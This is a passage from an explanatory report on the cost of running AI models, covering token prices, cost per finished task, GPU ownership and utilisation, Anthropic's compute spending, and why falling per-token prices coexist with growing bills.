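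The agent in the 20-call example writes more than usual. In the programmers' sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, a typical request produced only about 400 tokens of output and read most of its long input from a cache. Such a request costs about 8.6 cents at the prices of Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5, and cache reads account for nearly half of that. Vonk reports that Anthropic says cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. They make up only 6% in the 20-call example, because cached text on Fable 5.2 costs a fortieth of the normal input price and the agent writes so much.

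A task can also involve more than one agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model coordinating hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, on engineering work that lasts for days. If each subagent cost as much as the $5.96 task, a thousand would cost about $6,000, as much as 1.5 million short chats.

### Fast and slow tiers

Anthropic charges half price for batch requests, which it processes when convenient, and double for *fast mode*, which writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. Opus 5.5 output therefore costs $10 per million tokens in batch, $20 at the standard rate and $40 in fast mode. *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker's page on a Google model released in November, lists a similar range of output prices, from $7.50 on the "flex" tier to $15 on the standard tier and $27 on "priority".

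mlechner puts typical slow tiers at 30 to 80 tokens per second and fast ones above 100. Faster still are services on specialised chips, such as the version of OpenAI's Codex that runs at 1,000 tokens per second on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. These chips cost more to make than Nvidia's, and developers have to adapt their software to them.

Speed changes the customer's price by about fourfold, but it can change the provider's cost by more. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K2 on one rack, slightly more than doubling each user's speed raised the cost twelvefold. That comparison started from a very cheap setting in which many users shared the rack, and Anthropic doesn't publish its batch sizes, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a doubled price covers the extra cost of fast mode.

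### The price of a finished task

Customers want finished work, and models vary a lot in how many tokens they need to complete it, so Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, also measures cost per task. For its general index, it divides the total cost of running a model through every test by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* covers 322 tasks, with three attempts at each, and applies list prices with discounts for cached text.

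Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares three coding agents with almost the same score:

| Model and effort setting | Input / output price per million tokens | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | $3 / $15 | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | $4 / $20 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | $8 / $40 | 58 | $15.47 |

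Opus tokens cost a third more than Neon's, but its tasks cost 84% more, so Opus must have used more tokens or a more expensive mix of them. Fable's input and output tokens cost twice as much as Opus's, but its tasks cost only 23% more. Each model ran inside its maker's agent program, Antigravity for Neon and Claude Code for the others, so the programs may account for some of the difference.

In that comparison, the model with the cheapest tokens also finished the tasks most cheaply. This wasn't true of two of Google's own models. Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks before Neon, was temporarily discounted to $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than Neon. On the general index, Carbon cost $7.76 per task at its standard price and half that, $3.88, with the discount. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at its "high" effort setting matched Carbon's score for less than half of Carbon's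 standard cost per task, so Neon cost less per task than the discounted Carbon even though its tokens cost 50% more.

The effort setting matters as much as the choice of model. Neon cost $6.44 per task at "xhigh", at least two-thirds more than at "high", and scored one point higher.

Estimates that start from an assumed number of tokens can be far off. Anthropic's pricing example is a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the average coding task on the same model at its highest effort setting cost more than 20 times as much.

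The number of tokens in the same text also varies between models. Claude models from version 4.7 on split text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier did, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. A price of $2 per million tokens on a newer model is therefore equivalent to about $2.60 per million by the older count.

Failures add to the price of success. If a customer can recognise a bad answer and simply tries again, then on average

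cost per correct answer = (price per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

If a cheap model costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, and an expensive one costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time, a correct answer costs on average $1.50 from the cheap model and $1.25 from the expensive one, before any checking. If someone also spends $4 worth of time checking each attempt, a correct answer costs $21.50 from the cheap model and $6.25 from the expensive one.

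*From Hype to ROI* reaches a similar conclusion using a model that also includes the time staff spend checking answers and redoing failed work. It simulated the use of language models in security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible computer intrusions. Most of the set-ups lost money. Whether one paid off depended mainly on how much work the language model could do unsupervised, which required accuracy. The language model's price was secondary. These simulated results cover one kind of office, where staff and mistakes are expensive. A company sorting millions of product reviews would care much more about the price.

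Harder work can also justify the more expensive model. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% and Opus 5.5 on 21.3%. If both used the same number of tokens per project, Fable would cost twice as much per attempt but about the same per completed project, and it would complete nearly twice as many. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday work.

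Cheap tokens often mean cheap tasks. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to an Artificial Analysis chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 and cost about $0.028 per task. Models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much, and those that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3. V4 Flash therefore saves a lot of money on the tasks it can do. The chart used an earlier version of the general index, so its figures aren't comparable with the November ones.

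### What list prices reveal about cost

Price and cost are only loosely connected. Google halved Carbon's price for a few weeks, although the machines needed to run it didn't change. Similarly, Anthropic's premium for fast mode was three times the normal price for Opus 4.6 and is twice the normal price for Opus 5.5, for roughly the same gain in speed. Large customers may also pay less than the list price, since Anthropic negotiates discounts with them.

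A price list can still set a rough upper limit on the cost of serving a model. Anthropic sells batch output from Opus 5.5 at $10 per million tokens, so unless it loses money on those sales, the computing costs less than that. The limit applies only to batch work, because faster service uses the machines less efficiently. The true cost may also be far lower. LMSYS put the cost of writing a million tokens with DeepSeek-V3 at $0.20, one-fiftieth of the batch price for Opus. Opus may be a much larger model, Anthropic may have more idle machines to pay for, or most of the difference may be margin that goes towards research and the next model, but the price alone doesn't show which.

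## What the machines cost and how fully they are used

The cost of a token depends on the price of a GPU-hour, which most of the examples so far have assumed to be $2 for an H100. That price covers much more than the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership* also includes the server around the chip, networking, power and cooling equipment, the building, financing and maintenance, spread over the hours the owner expects the machine to run.

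### What makes up a GPU-hour

Here is a rough breakdown for a company that buys H100s and keeps them switched on around the clock for four years:

| Part of the cost | Assumption, per GPU | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $30,000 over four years | $0.86 |
| Networking | $5,000 over four years | $0.14 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $8,750 over 15 years | $0.07 |
| Maintenance | 3% of the equipment price each year | $0.12 |
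| Electricity | 1.4 kW at $0.08 per kWh | $0.11 |
| Interest | four-year loan for the equipment at 10% | $0.22 |
| Total | | $1.52 |

The server price, $240,000 for eight GPUs, comes from *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a guide by the GPU vendor CloudRift. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that GPUs and other gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so $35,000 of equipment implies about $8,750 in building costs. The maintenance rate comes from *Beyond Benchmarks*. The other inputs are round-number assumptions. The 1.4 kW figure includes the GPU's share of the power for the server and cooling.

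Buying and financing the equipment makes up about 80% of the total cost, and electricity about 7%. An older SemiAnalysis estimate was almost the same, at $1.525 an hour for an operator with a poor data centre and 13% debt.

The price of the equipment, its useful life and the interest rate can each change the total a lot. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, put Nvidia's own eight-H100 system at $300,000 to $460,000 in July 2026. At the top of that range, the server alone would cost $1.64 per GPU-hour. CloudRift assumes a 20% loan, which would raise interest from $0.22 to $0.46 per GPU-hour, though it notes that established companies can borrow at 5–10%. The server and networking would cost $1.33 per GPU-hour instead of $1.00 if they lasted only three years, and $0.67 if they lasted six.

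Nobody knows in advance how long a card will stay useful. According to IntuitionLabs, H100 cards that sold for $40,000 in late 2023 now sell used for $6,000 to $22,000. A card that loses its value evenly over four years would now be worth about $14,000, the middle of that range. Rents suggest a longer life. SemiAnalysis found that rents on one-year H100 contracts had risen 40% from their low in October 2025, although the chip dates from 2022.

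Renting costs more than owning. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual deals at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, the idealised H100 with 30 users costs $0.60 per million tokens, up from $0.44 at $2. The owner earns nothing while a machine is unrented, so the gap between the $1.52 hourly cost of owning and the $2.74 rental price isn't all profit. At those figures, the owner must rent the machine out about 55% of the time to break even.

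A customer who switches from renting at $2.74 an hour to owning saves about $2.50 an hour after paying for electricity and maintenance. Those savings repay $35,000 of equipment in about 14,000 hours, or 19 months of continuous use, which is within IntuitionLabs' estimate of 18 to 24 months of heavy use.

### Electricity per answer

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, counting servers, idle reserve machines and cooling as well as the AI chips. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs

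0.00024 kWh × $0.08 = $0.00002

A billion such prompts would use about $19,000 of electricity. Even at three times that electricity rate, each prompt would cost less than a hundredth of a cent. The machine's time costs more than the electricity. The H100 in the table would use 0.24 watt-hours in about 0.6 seconds, and that much time on it costs about $0.00026. This is only a rough guide to Google's costs, since Google has its own chips.

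A median also hides the long answers. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured how energy grows with length. They ran five small open-weight models, three dense and two mixture-of-experts, on one H100 and one H200, a version with more and faster memory. The prompts were random tokens, and each reply had to run to an exact length. The researchers read the GPU's built-in energy counter before and after each run, then fitted a straight line to replies of 10, 128 and 512 tokens:

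energy of a request = fixed part + (energy per output token × output tokens)

The fixed part of a request's energy use includes reading the prompt and setting up the reply. For Llama 3.2 1B on the H200, with 16 requests at once and 2,048-token prompts, it was about 17 joules per request, and each output token added 0.35 joules. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) A 10-token reply therefore uses about 21 joules, or 2.1 per token, and a 512-token reply uses about 197, or 0.39 per token. The long reply uses about a fifth as much energy per token but more than nine times as much in total. The formula was nearly exact for 512-token replies, but for one setup it was 39% off for 10-token replies.

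Running more requests together spread the fixed part of the energy use across them, but the savings were smaller with long prompts. For 10-token replies from the same model, a batch of 16 cut the energy per token by about 83% with 512-token prompts, but by only about 15% with 4,096-token prompts.

Energy use also doesn't rise in a straight line with length for very long replies. With Llama 3.1 8B in batches of 16, the energy per token rose from 0.55 joules in a 128-token reply to 2.36 in an 8,192-token one, probably because the chip has to reread a growing KV cache for every token. The longer reply had 64 times as many tokens and used about 275 times the energy, but that was only 5.4 watt-hours, or $0.0004 of electricity.

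The same model used 0.2 watt-hours for a 512-token reply to a 2,048-token prompt. That is about as much as Google's median prompt uses, even though the model is small and the GPU's counter leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling. A large provider with bigger batches and better software should use much less for a model of that size.

### Idle machines

Leaving a GPU idle saves very little. For the owner in the table, an idle hour saves at most 11 cents of the $1.52 hourly cost, and in practice less, because a GPU draws power just to keep a model in memory. This standby power accounted for 61% of the energy in the lightest load whose energy use Vellaisamy and colleagues broke down. A company renting the GPU at a fixed hourly rate saves nothing.

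Idle hours are hard to avoid because people use a service at similar times of day. Suppose a provider's machines are full for eight working hours, half full for another eight and 10% full overnight. On average they are 53% full, but the provider has to pay for enough machines to cover the busiest hours, plus some in reserve. The cost of a token then follows from a simple rule:

cost per token = cost per token at full use ÷ utilisation

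For the H100 at $2.74 an hour, writing 1,260 tokens per second when full, this gives:

| Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 million | $0.60 |
| 80% | 3.6 million | $0.76 |
| 50% | 2.3 million | $1.21 |
| 20% | 0.9 million | $3.02 |

Going from 20% to 50% saves $1.81 per million tokens, while going from 50% to 80% saves only $0.45.

Utilisation here means the tokens a machine produces as a share of the most it could produce. Patil points out that Nvidia's monitoring software instead measures the share of time the chip is running any program, which can be high even with a single user. In his tests of three models in two number formats, a million output tokens cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request per second as at full load. He found that most cost calculators leave out the effect of load because they ask only for the model and the number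 of tokens, and that two published analyses assumed 100% and 80% utilisation.

The number of requests in progress equals the number arriving per second times the seconds each one takes, a rule called Little's law. A 400-token reply at 42 tokens per second takes about 9.5 seconds, so just over three new requests must arrive every second to keep 30 in progress on the H100.

Large services need proportionally much less spare capacity for chance surges in demand. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about its square root. A service that averages 30 requests in progress will often be five or six above or below that (about 18%), while one that averages 30,000 varies by about 170 (0.6%). Size doesn't reduce the daily swing in demand, though, unless the users are spread across time zones.

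Gains from scale on a single server run out quickly. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the AI team at Winning Health, a health technology company, ran 2,993 medical requests on two A800s, a type of Nvidia GPU. It estimated the cost of the pair at $1.58 an hour and changed how many requests ran at once. These are the results for one of the team's own models, WiNGPT-2.7:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, each request | Time for the whole test | Cost of the whole test |
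|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 1,387 seconds | $0.61 |
| 16 | 26 | 830 seconds | $0.36 |
| 48 | 16 | 461 seconds | $0.20 |
| 128 | 7 | 378 seconds | $0.17 |

Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by two-thirds. Raising it to 128 saved only another 18% and more than halved the speed of each reply. The team set a minimum of 20 tokens per second for doctors working interactively, and WiNGPT-2.7 fell below that at 48 requests. A newer model, WiNGPT-3.5, still ran at 21 tokens per second at that load, and its cost for the test had fallen from $0.89 to $0.34.

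The pattern agrees with Patil's, but the individual figures need some caution. The results for another model, GLM-4-32B, list the same speed at five different loads, which is probably a copying error. The pair's hourly cost of $1.58 leaves out the server, networking and staff, and assumes the GPUs are never idle. The team notes that real use may be nearer 70%, which would raise it to about $2.26.

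### The cost of one more answer

Averages like these don't give the cost of one extra answer. Take a 400-token reply on the same H100, which uses about a third of a second of the machine's time:

| Situation | What the extra reply costs the provider | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Machine has room | Electricity | $0.00001 at most |
| Machine is full, and the reply displaces tokens that would sell at $2 per million | Lost sales | $0.0008 |
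| Provider adds machines and fills them completely | Share of the rent | $0.00024 |
| Provider adds machines and keeps them 50% busy | Share of the rent | $0.00048 |

The first two rows are short-run marginal costs, when the number of machines is fixed, and the last two are long-run costs, when the provider can add more. The same reply can therefore cost 80 times as much at a busy time as at a quiet one, although the user sees no difference. Capacity also comes in whole machines. If a few extra users force the provider to rent another GPU, together they cost the provider $2.74 an hour until more users arrive to share the GPU.

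Providers can use quiet hours by offering discounts on batch work. Suppose chat users paying $2 per million tokens keep the H100 half busy. The provider earns $4.54 an hour, or $1.80 after rent. Filling another 30% of capacity with batch work at half price adds $1.36 an hour and no extra rent, so the provider keeps $3.16. The discount pays off as long as the batch work runs in quiet hours. If it ran at peak times, the provider would need more machines to serve customers paying half price.

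Some providers have charged less at night. For several months of 2025, DeepSeek cut its API prices by 50% to 75% in the early morning, China time. A provider can also use machines that customers aren't using for its own research, if the work can stop when customers return.

Subscriptions need a different approach because subscribers pay nothing extra for their next question, whatever the hour. Providers therefore cap usage. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, Claude's $100 and $200 monthly plans offer larger allowances than the $20 plan, and customers can pay for more once they reach a limit. Refusing a request frees a machine for someone else at a busy time but saves only a little electricity at 3 a.m. A fixed weekly allowance counts both requests equally, so it controls a provider's total use better than its peaks.

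### Anthropic's short-term compute

A provider whose demand grows faster than its long contracts deliver machines can rent extra capacity for a shorter period at a higher price. Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour on a multi-year contract and $3 at short notice. The long contract costs $2 every hour whether or not the provider needs the machine, so it is cheaper only if the provider needs the machine more than two-thirds of the time. Renting at short notice can therefore cost less in total for a short surge, or for growth that may not last.

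Anthropic bought a lot of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. In the filing for its share sale, it reported "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments", at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by about three-quarters, to $9.9 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed the fall mainly on short-term compute.

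The $5.0 billion is the whole bill for that capacity. The extra cost is only the amount above what the same machines would have cost on a long contract. The margin fell by four percentage points, or about $0.7 billion on $17.0 billion of revenue. If Anthropic had bought no short-term compute the quarter before, a premium of about 16% over the long-contract price would have been enough to cause the whole fall. A 50% premium would have added $1.7 billion in costs, equal to ten points of margin, and savings elsewhere would have had to offset more than half of it.

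Lower prices probably contributed too. Nolan reports that price cuts in new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. With the same usage and costs, that money would have raised the adjusted margin by about three points. But customers might have used less at the old prices, so the cuts may have cost Anthropic less than that.

These figures show that the provider's newest capacity costs more per hour than the rest, so growth raised its average cost. They don't give a cost per answer, because the $9.9 billion also covers computing for purposes other than serving customers, as Sacra notes.

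Anthropic expects to replace the short-term machines with cheaper long-term capacity. By the November filing, it had committed to spending about $895 billion over the coming decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, about 1.8 times a year's spending at the third-quarter rate. Tully calculated that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of the $630 billion of infrastructure contracts listed in the earlier version of the filing.

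## Why prices per token fall while bills grow

Anthropic is buying so much capacity because its customers use far more tokens each quarter, even as the price of a token falls. Use has also grown on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that use there rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The average price paid fell by only 17% a year, so spending must have risen several thousandfold.

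### How fast prices fall

Individual models rarely get cheaper. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's list price changed in only 3.5% of the weeks it was on sale. Prices fall mainly because new models do the same work for less, so researchers usually track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of ability, such as a test score.

In 2024 the venture capital firm a16z found that the price of matching GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen tenfold a year, from $60 per million tokens in 2021 to $0.06 with a small Llama model three years later. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending heavily on the level chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, put the fall at five- to tenfold a year.

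The first two series compare prices per token, which makes a model that reasons at length look cheaper than it is. Epoch AI's newest series measures the cost of whole answers instead. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Across the five tests, the cost of a fixed score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 75-fold a year when models had just reached the score and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

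Two studies of list prices found much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated each model's ability from its test scores, then used a regression to find how the price per token changed at constant ability. Zhang and colleagues did a similar analysis for OpenRouter, giving more weight to heavily used models.

| Series | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a test score, from 2023 | 13-fold |
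| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token at constant ability, weighted by use, 2024–2026 | 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant ability, all models equal, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |

Epoch AI's method picks the cheapest model at each moment, which may be one that few people use. The result also depends on the choice of tests, because a model can do better on a well-known test than on real work if the questions leaked into its training data. When Zhu dropped six tests that showed signs of this, the estimated fall in price shrank from 40% to 29% a year.

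Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano were added to the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but that test is weak evidence either way because its token counts all came from a single measurement in mid-2026. A company budgeting for next year should probably rely on the slower rates of decline, since it buys a mixture of models and can't switch to the cheapest one every month.

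### Where the savings come from

Existing estimates allow only a rough split of Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall. Roodman and Bye found that it was six times as fast as the fall in the price of compute, which implies that compute prices fall about 1.5-fold each year. Newer chips may help agents more than that. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold that year, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much of this work. Combined with the 1.5-fold fall in compute prices, that gives a gain of about 2.7-fold.

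Developers also get the same ability out of smaller models, for example through *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold a year. The cost of serving falls by less. By a common rule of thumb, developers increase a model's size and the amount of text it trains on in proportion, so training compute grows with the square of the size. Sixfold less training compute then means a model about 2.4 times smaller (the square root of six), and each of its tokens costs roughly 2.4 times less to produce.

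| Source of the saving | Rough gain per year |
|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.5- to 2.7-fold |
| Smaller models of equal ability | 2.4-fold |
| Serving software, shorter reasoning and thinner margins | 2- to 3.5-fold |
| All together | 13-fold |

The third row is simply what remains after the first two, so it absorbs all their errors.

Shorter reasoning can make a task cheaper even when each token costs more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million in December. Token use fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so the newer model's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

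The gain from serving software is harder to isolate. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that running a model with a trillion weights will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. At that rate, chips and software together would cut the cost of running a model of fixed size about 1.6-fold a year.

A provider that cuts its margin from 80% to 50% lowers its price 2.5-fold, but it can't repeat that every year. Over a few months, though, thinner margins may explain much of a price drop. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% soon after its release, and new chips are unlikely to have arrived that fast. Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*. Its costs per dollar of sales fell from $1.94 to about $0.60, so at least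 in that year its costs fell faster than its prices.

### Why customers use more tokens

Cheaper tokens make longer jobs worth doing. Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, and reasoning adds more tokens. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of ability falls, but the cost of running the best model available at the time on a test rises three- to eighteenfold a year.

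Customers also keep moving to newer models. On OpenRouter, a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of revenue there, and it lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Because of this switching, buyers got most of the improvement as better answers, and a 71% annual fall in the price of a given ability became only a 17% fall in the price they paid.

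That habit may be weakening among businesses. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, found that frontier models' share of its customers' usage fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September. Its chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for staff.

### Price times tokens

A customer's bill follows from two numbers:

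total bill = price per token × tokens used

Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million and pays $1,000. The price then falls by four-fifths, to $2. If use rises tenfold, to a billion tokens, the bill doubles to $2,000. Economists call the strength of this response the *price elasticity* of demand. For changes this large, the usual measure divides the logarithm of the change in use by the logarithm of the change in price:

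elasticity = log(10) ÷ log(0.2) = −1.4

| Rise in use after the price falls from $10 to $2 | New bill | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $600 | −0.7 |
| 5-fold | $1,000 | −1 |
| 10-fold | $2,000 | −1.4 |

At −1 the extra use exactly cancels the price cut. Anything further from zero makes the bill grow.

The elasticity is harder to calculate from real bills, because use also grows for reasons unrelated to price. Suppose better models would have led the company to use four times as many tokens even without the price cut. At the old price it would have paid $4,000, so the cut saved it $2,000 even though its bill doubled. Only the remaining 2.5-fold rise in use was a response to price, so the elasticity was about −0.6.

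Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand of about −0.7 for a typical model on OpenRouter, which would mean that cutting a model's price lowers its maker's revenue. They doubt the figure, partly because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. A company maximising its profit also shouldn't set a price where charging more would raise its revenue.

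Paid use of large models rose 79% in November 2026 from the month before, while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose 8%. The average price falls when buyers switch to cheaper models as well as when providers cut prices, so these figures don't cleanly measure how strongly demand responds to price.

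### Anthropic's price cuts

Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, and with the same usage, its third-quarter revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. Anthropic needed about 3.5% more usage at the new prices to make up for the lost revenue.

The estimate implies a much smaller price cut than Ramp's data do. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. If their share was the same in the third quarter and the whole reduction came from them, the average price cut was about 4%. Ramp's customers paid Anthropic 22% less per token in early September than on August 1. Ramp's figure also falls when customers choose cheaper models. Anthropic's cuts came partway through the quarter, so their effect should be larger in the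 fourth quarter.

### Companies surprised by their bills

Early in 2026 some large companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta ranked its heaviest users on a leaderboard, and some employees had agents do hours of pointless research to move up it, according to 龙's article *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实* on a Chinese financial news site. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

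Uber spent its annual budget for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in four months, then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. A consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The consultant is the only source for this claim. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The same article reports a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported savings from AI of less than 10%.

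Heavy use may also bring diminishing returns. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) reports data from Jellyfish, a software analytics company, showing that the developers who use AI the most were twice as productive but used ten times the resources.

Uber later quadrupled the number of employees using advanced AI tools without raising its total bill, according to CFi.CN's *优步数月烧完2026 AI预算 CTO称Tokenmaxxing时代结束* (2026). It made better use of prompt caching, changed the default models and showed engineers the hourly cost of their AI use.

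After talking to more than 50 companies, SemiAnalysis concluded that the press had exaggerated the problem and that the worst cases came from bad incentives. Most of the companies had set caps, some as low as $250 per person a month. Spending also varies widely. The top 1% of Ramp's customers spend about $90,000 per employee a year, while the median customer spends $136. Growth has slowed since the spring, and Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending on Ramp rose just 1.65% in October.

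### A temporary subsidy, or lasting cheapness

Some people in the industry expect prices to rise. *Don't get used to cheap AI*, an Axios article from early 2026, compares AI with Uber's early years, when investors paid for part of each ride. The AI companies were losing money, some got computing from partners at below-market rates, and shareholders would want profits once the companies went public. Nils Lehr made a related objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. If companies sell at a loss, some of the measured fall in price is a subsidy, and adding the losses back would show prices falling more slowly.

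The opposing view is that unit costs are falling fast enough to offset the price increase when any subsidy ends. Suppose a provider that sells at half its cost doubles its price to break even. If its costs keep falling at the rate Zhang and colleagues found for prices, the price would return to its old level in about seven months, or sixteen at Zhu's slower rate. Competition also limits how much any provider can charge. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

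So far the second view has held up better. Ramp's customers paid 41% less per token in September 2026 than in March, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But the subsidy argument is still persuasive for flat monthly plans, where the price doesn't rise with use. Promotional prices also end. Zhang and colleagues note that Google and DeepSeek raised the launch prices of two popular models after customers had adopted them.

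Neither view implies smaller bills. InternetUA cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will use 24 times as many tokens by 2030. If the average price paid keeps falling by 17% a year for four years, it will roughly halve, and total spending at the forecast volume will grow about elevenfold. To hold spending flat, the price would have to fall by about 55% a year.

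## Who pays when the weights are free

A company can also try to cut its AI bill by downloading an open-weight model, such as V4 Flash from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and running it on its own machines. In the opening example, it would pay nothing towards the $100 million of development, but its cost would fall to $0.002 per answer only if it kept its machines as busy as a large provider does.

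| Where the model runs | Who pays, and for what |
|---|---|
| The user's own computer | The user, for the computer and its electricity |
| Servers an organisation rents or owns | The organisation, for every hour, busy or idle, and for the staff who run them |
| A hosting company's servers | The customer, for each token; the host pays for the machines and carries the risk that they sit idle |

Only small models fit on an ordinary computer. Yotta Labs (2026), a hosting company, puts the practical minimum for V4 Flash at two H200s, and for its successor, V4.1 Flash, at a server with eight GPUs. A desktop that draws 300 watts and runs a smaller model at 30 tokens per second would take about nine hours to write a million tokens. It would use 2.8 kilowatt-hours, or $0.47 of electricity at $0.17 per kilowatt-hour. The host DeepInfra charges less, $0.18 per million output tokens, for V4 Flash, a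 much larger model, because it can process many users' requests together, while the desktop has only one user. A laptop that ran at the same speed on a tenth of the power would use about five cents of electricity. For a few questions a day, either amount is negligible, and the questions never leave the user's machine.

### DeepSeek's account of its own service

The fullest published record of what it takes to serve a large model comes from DeepSeek, which described one day of its service in early 2025. The day ran from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, and covered two models, V3 and R1. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial English translation, the service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved some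 servers to research and training. It assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens that day, 56.3% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. A server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second or generated about 14,800 output tokens. At those rates, input took about 95 servers and output about 131, which accounts for the average of 226.75. The daily bill therefore works out to roughly $0.06 per million input tokens, cached and new together, and $0.30 per million output tokens.

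DeepSeek then worked out what it would have earned if it had charged R1's list prices, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives, for every token:

| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,100 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 billion | | about $562,000 |

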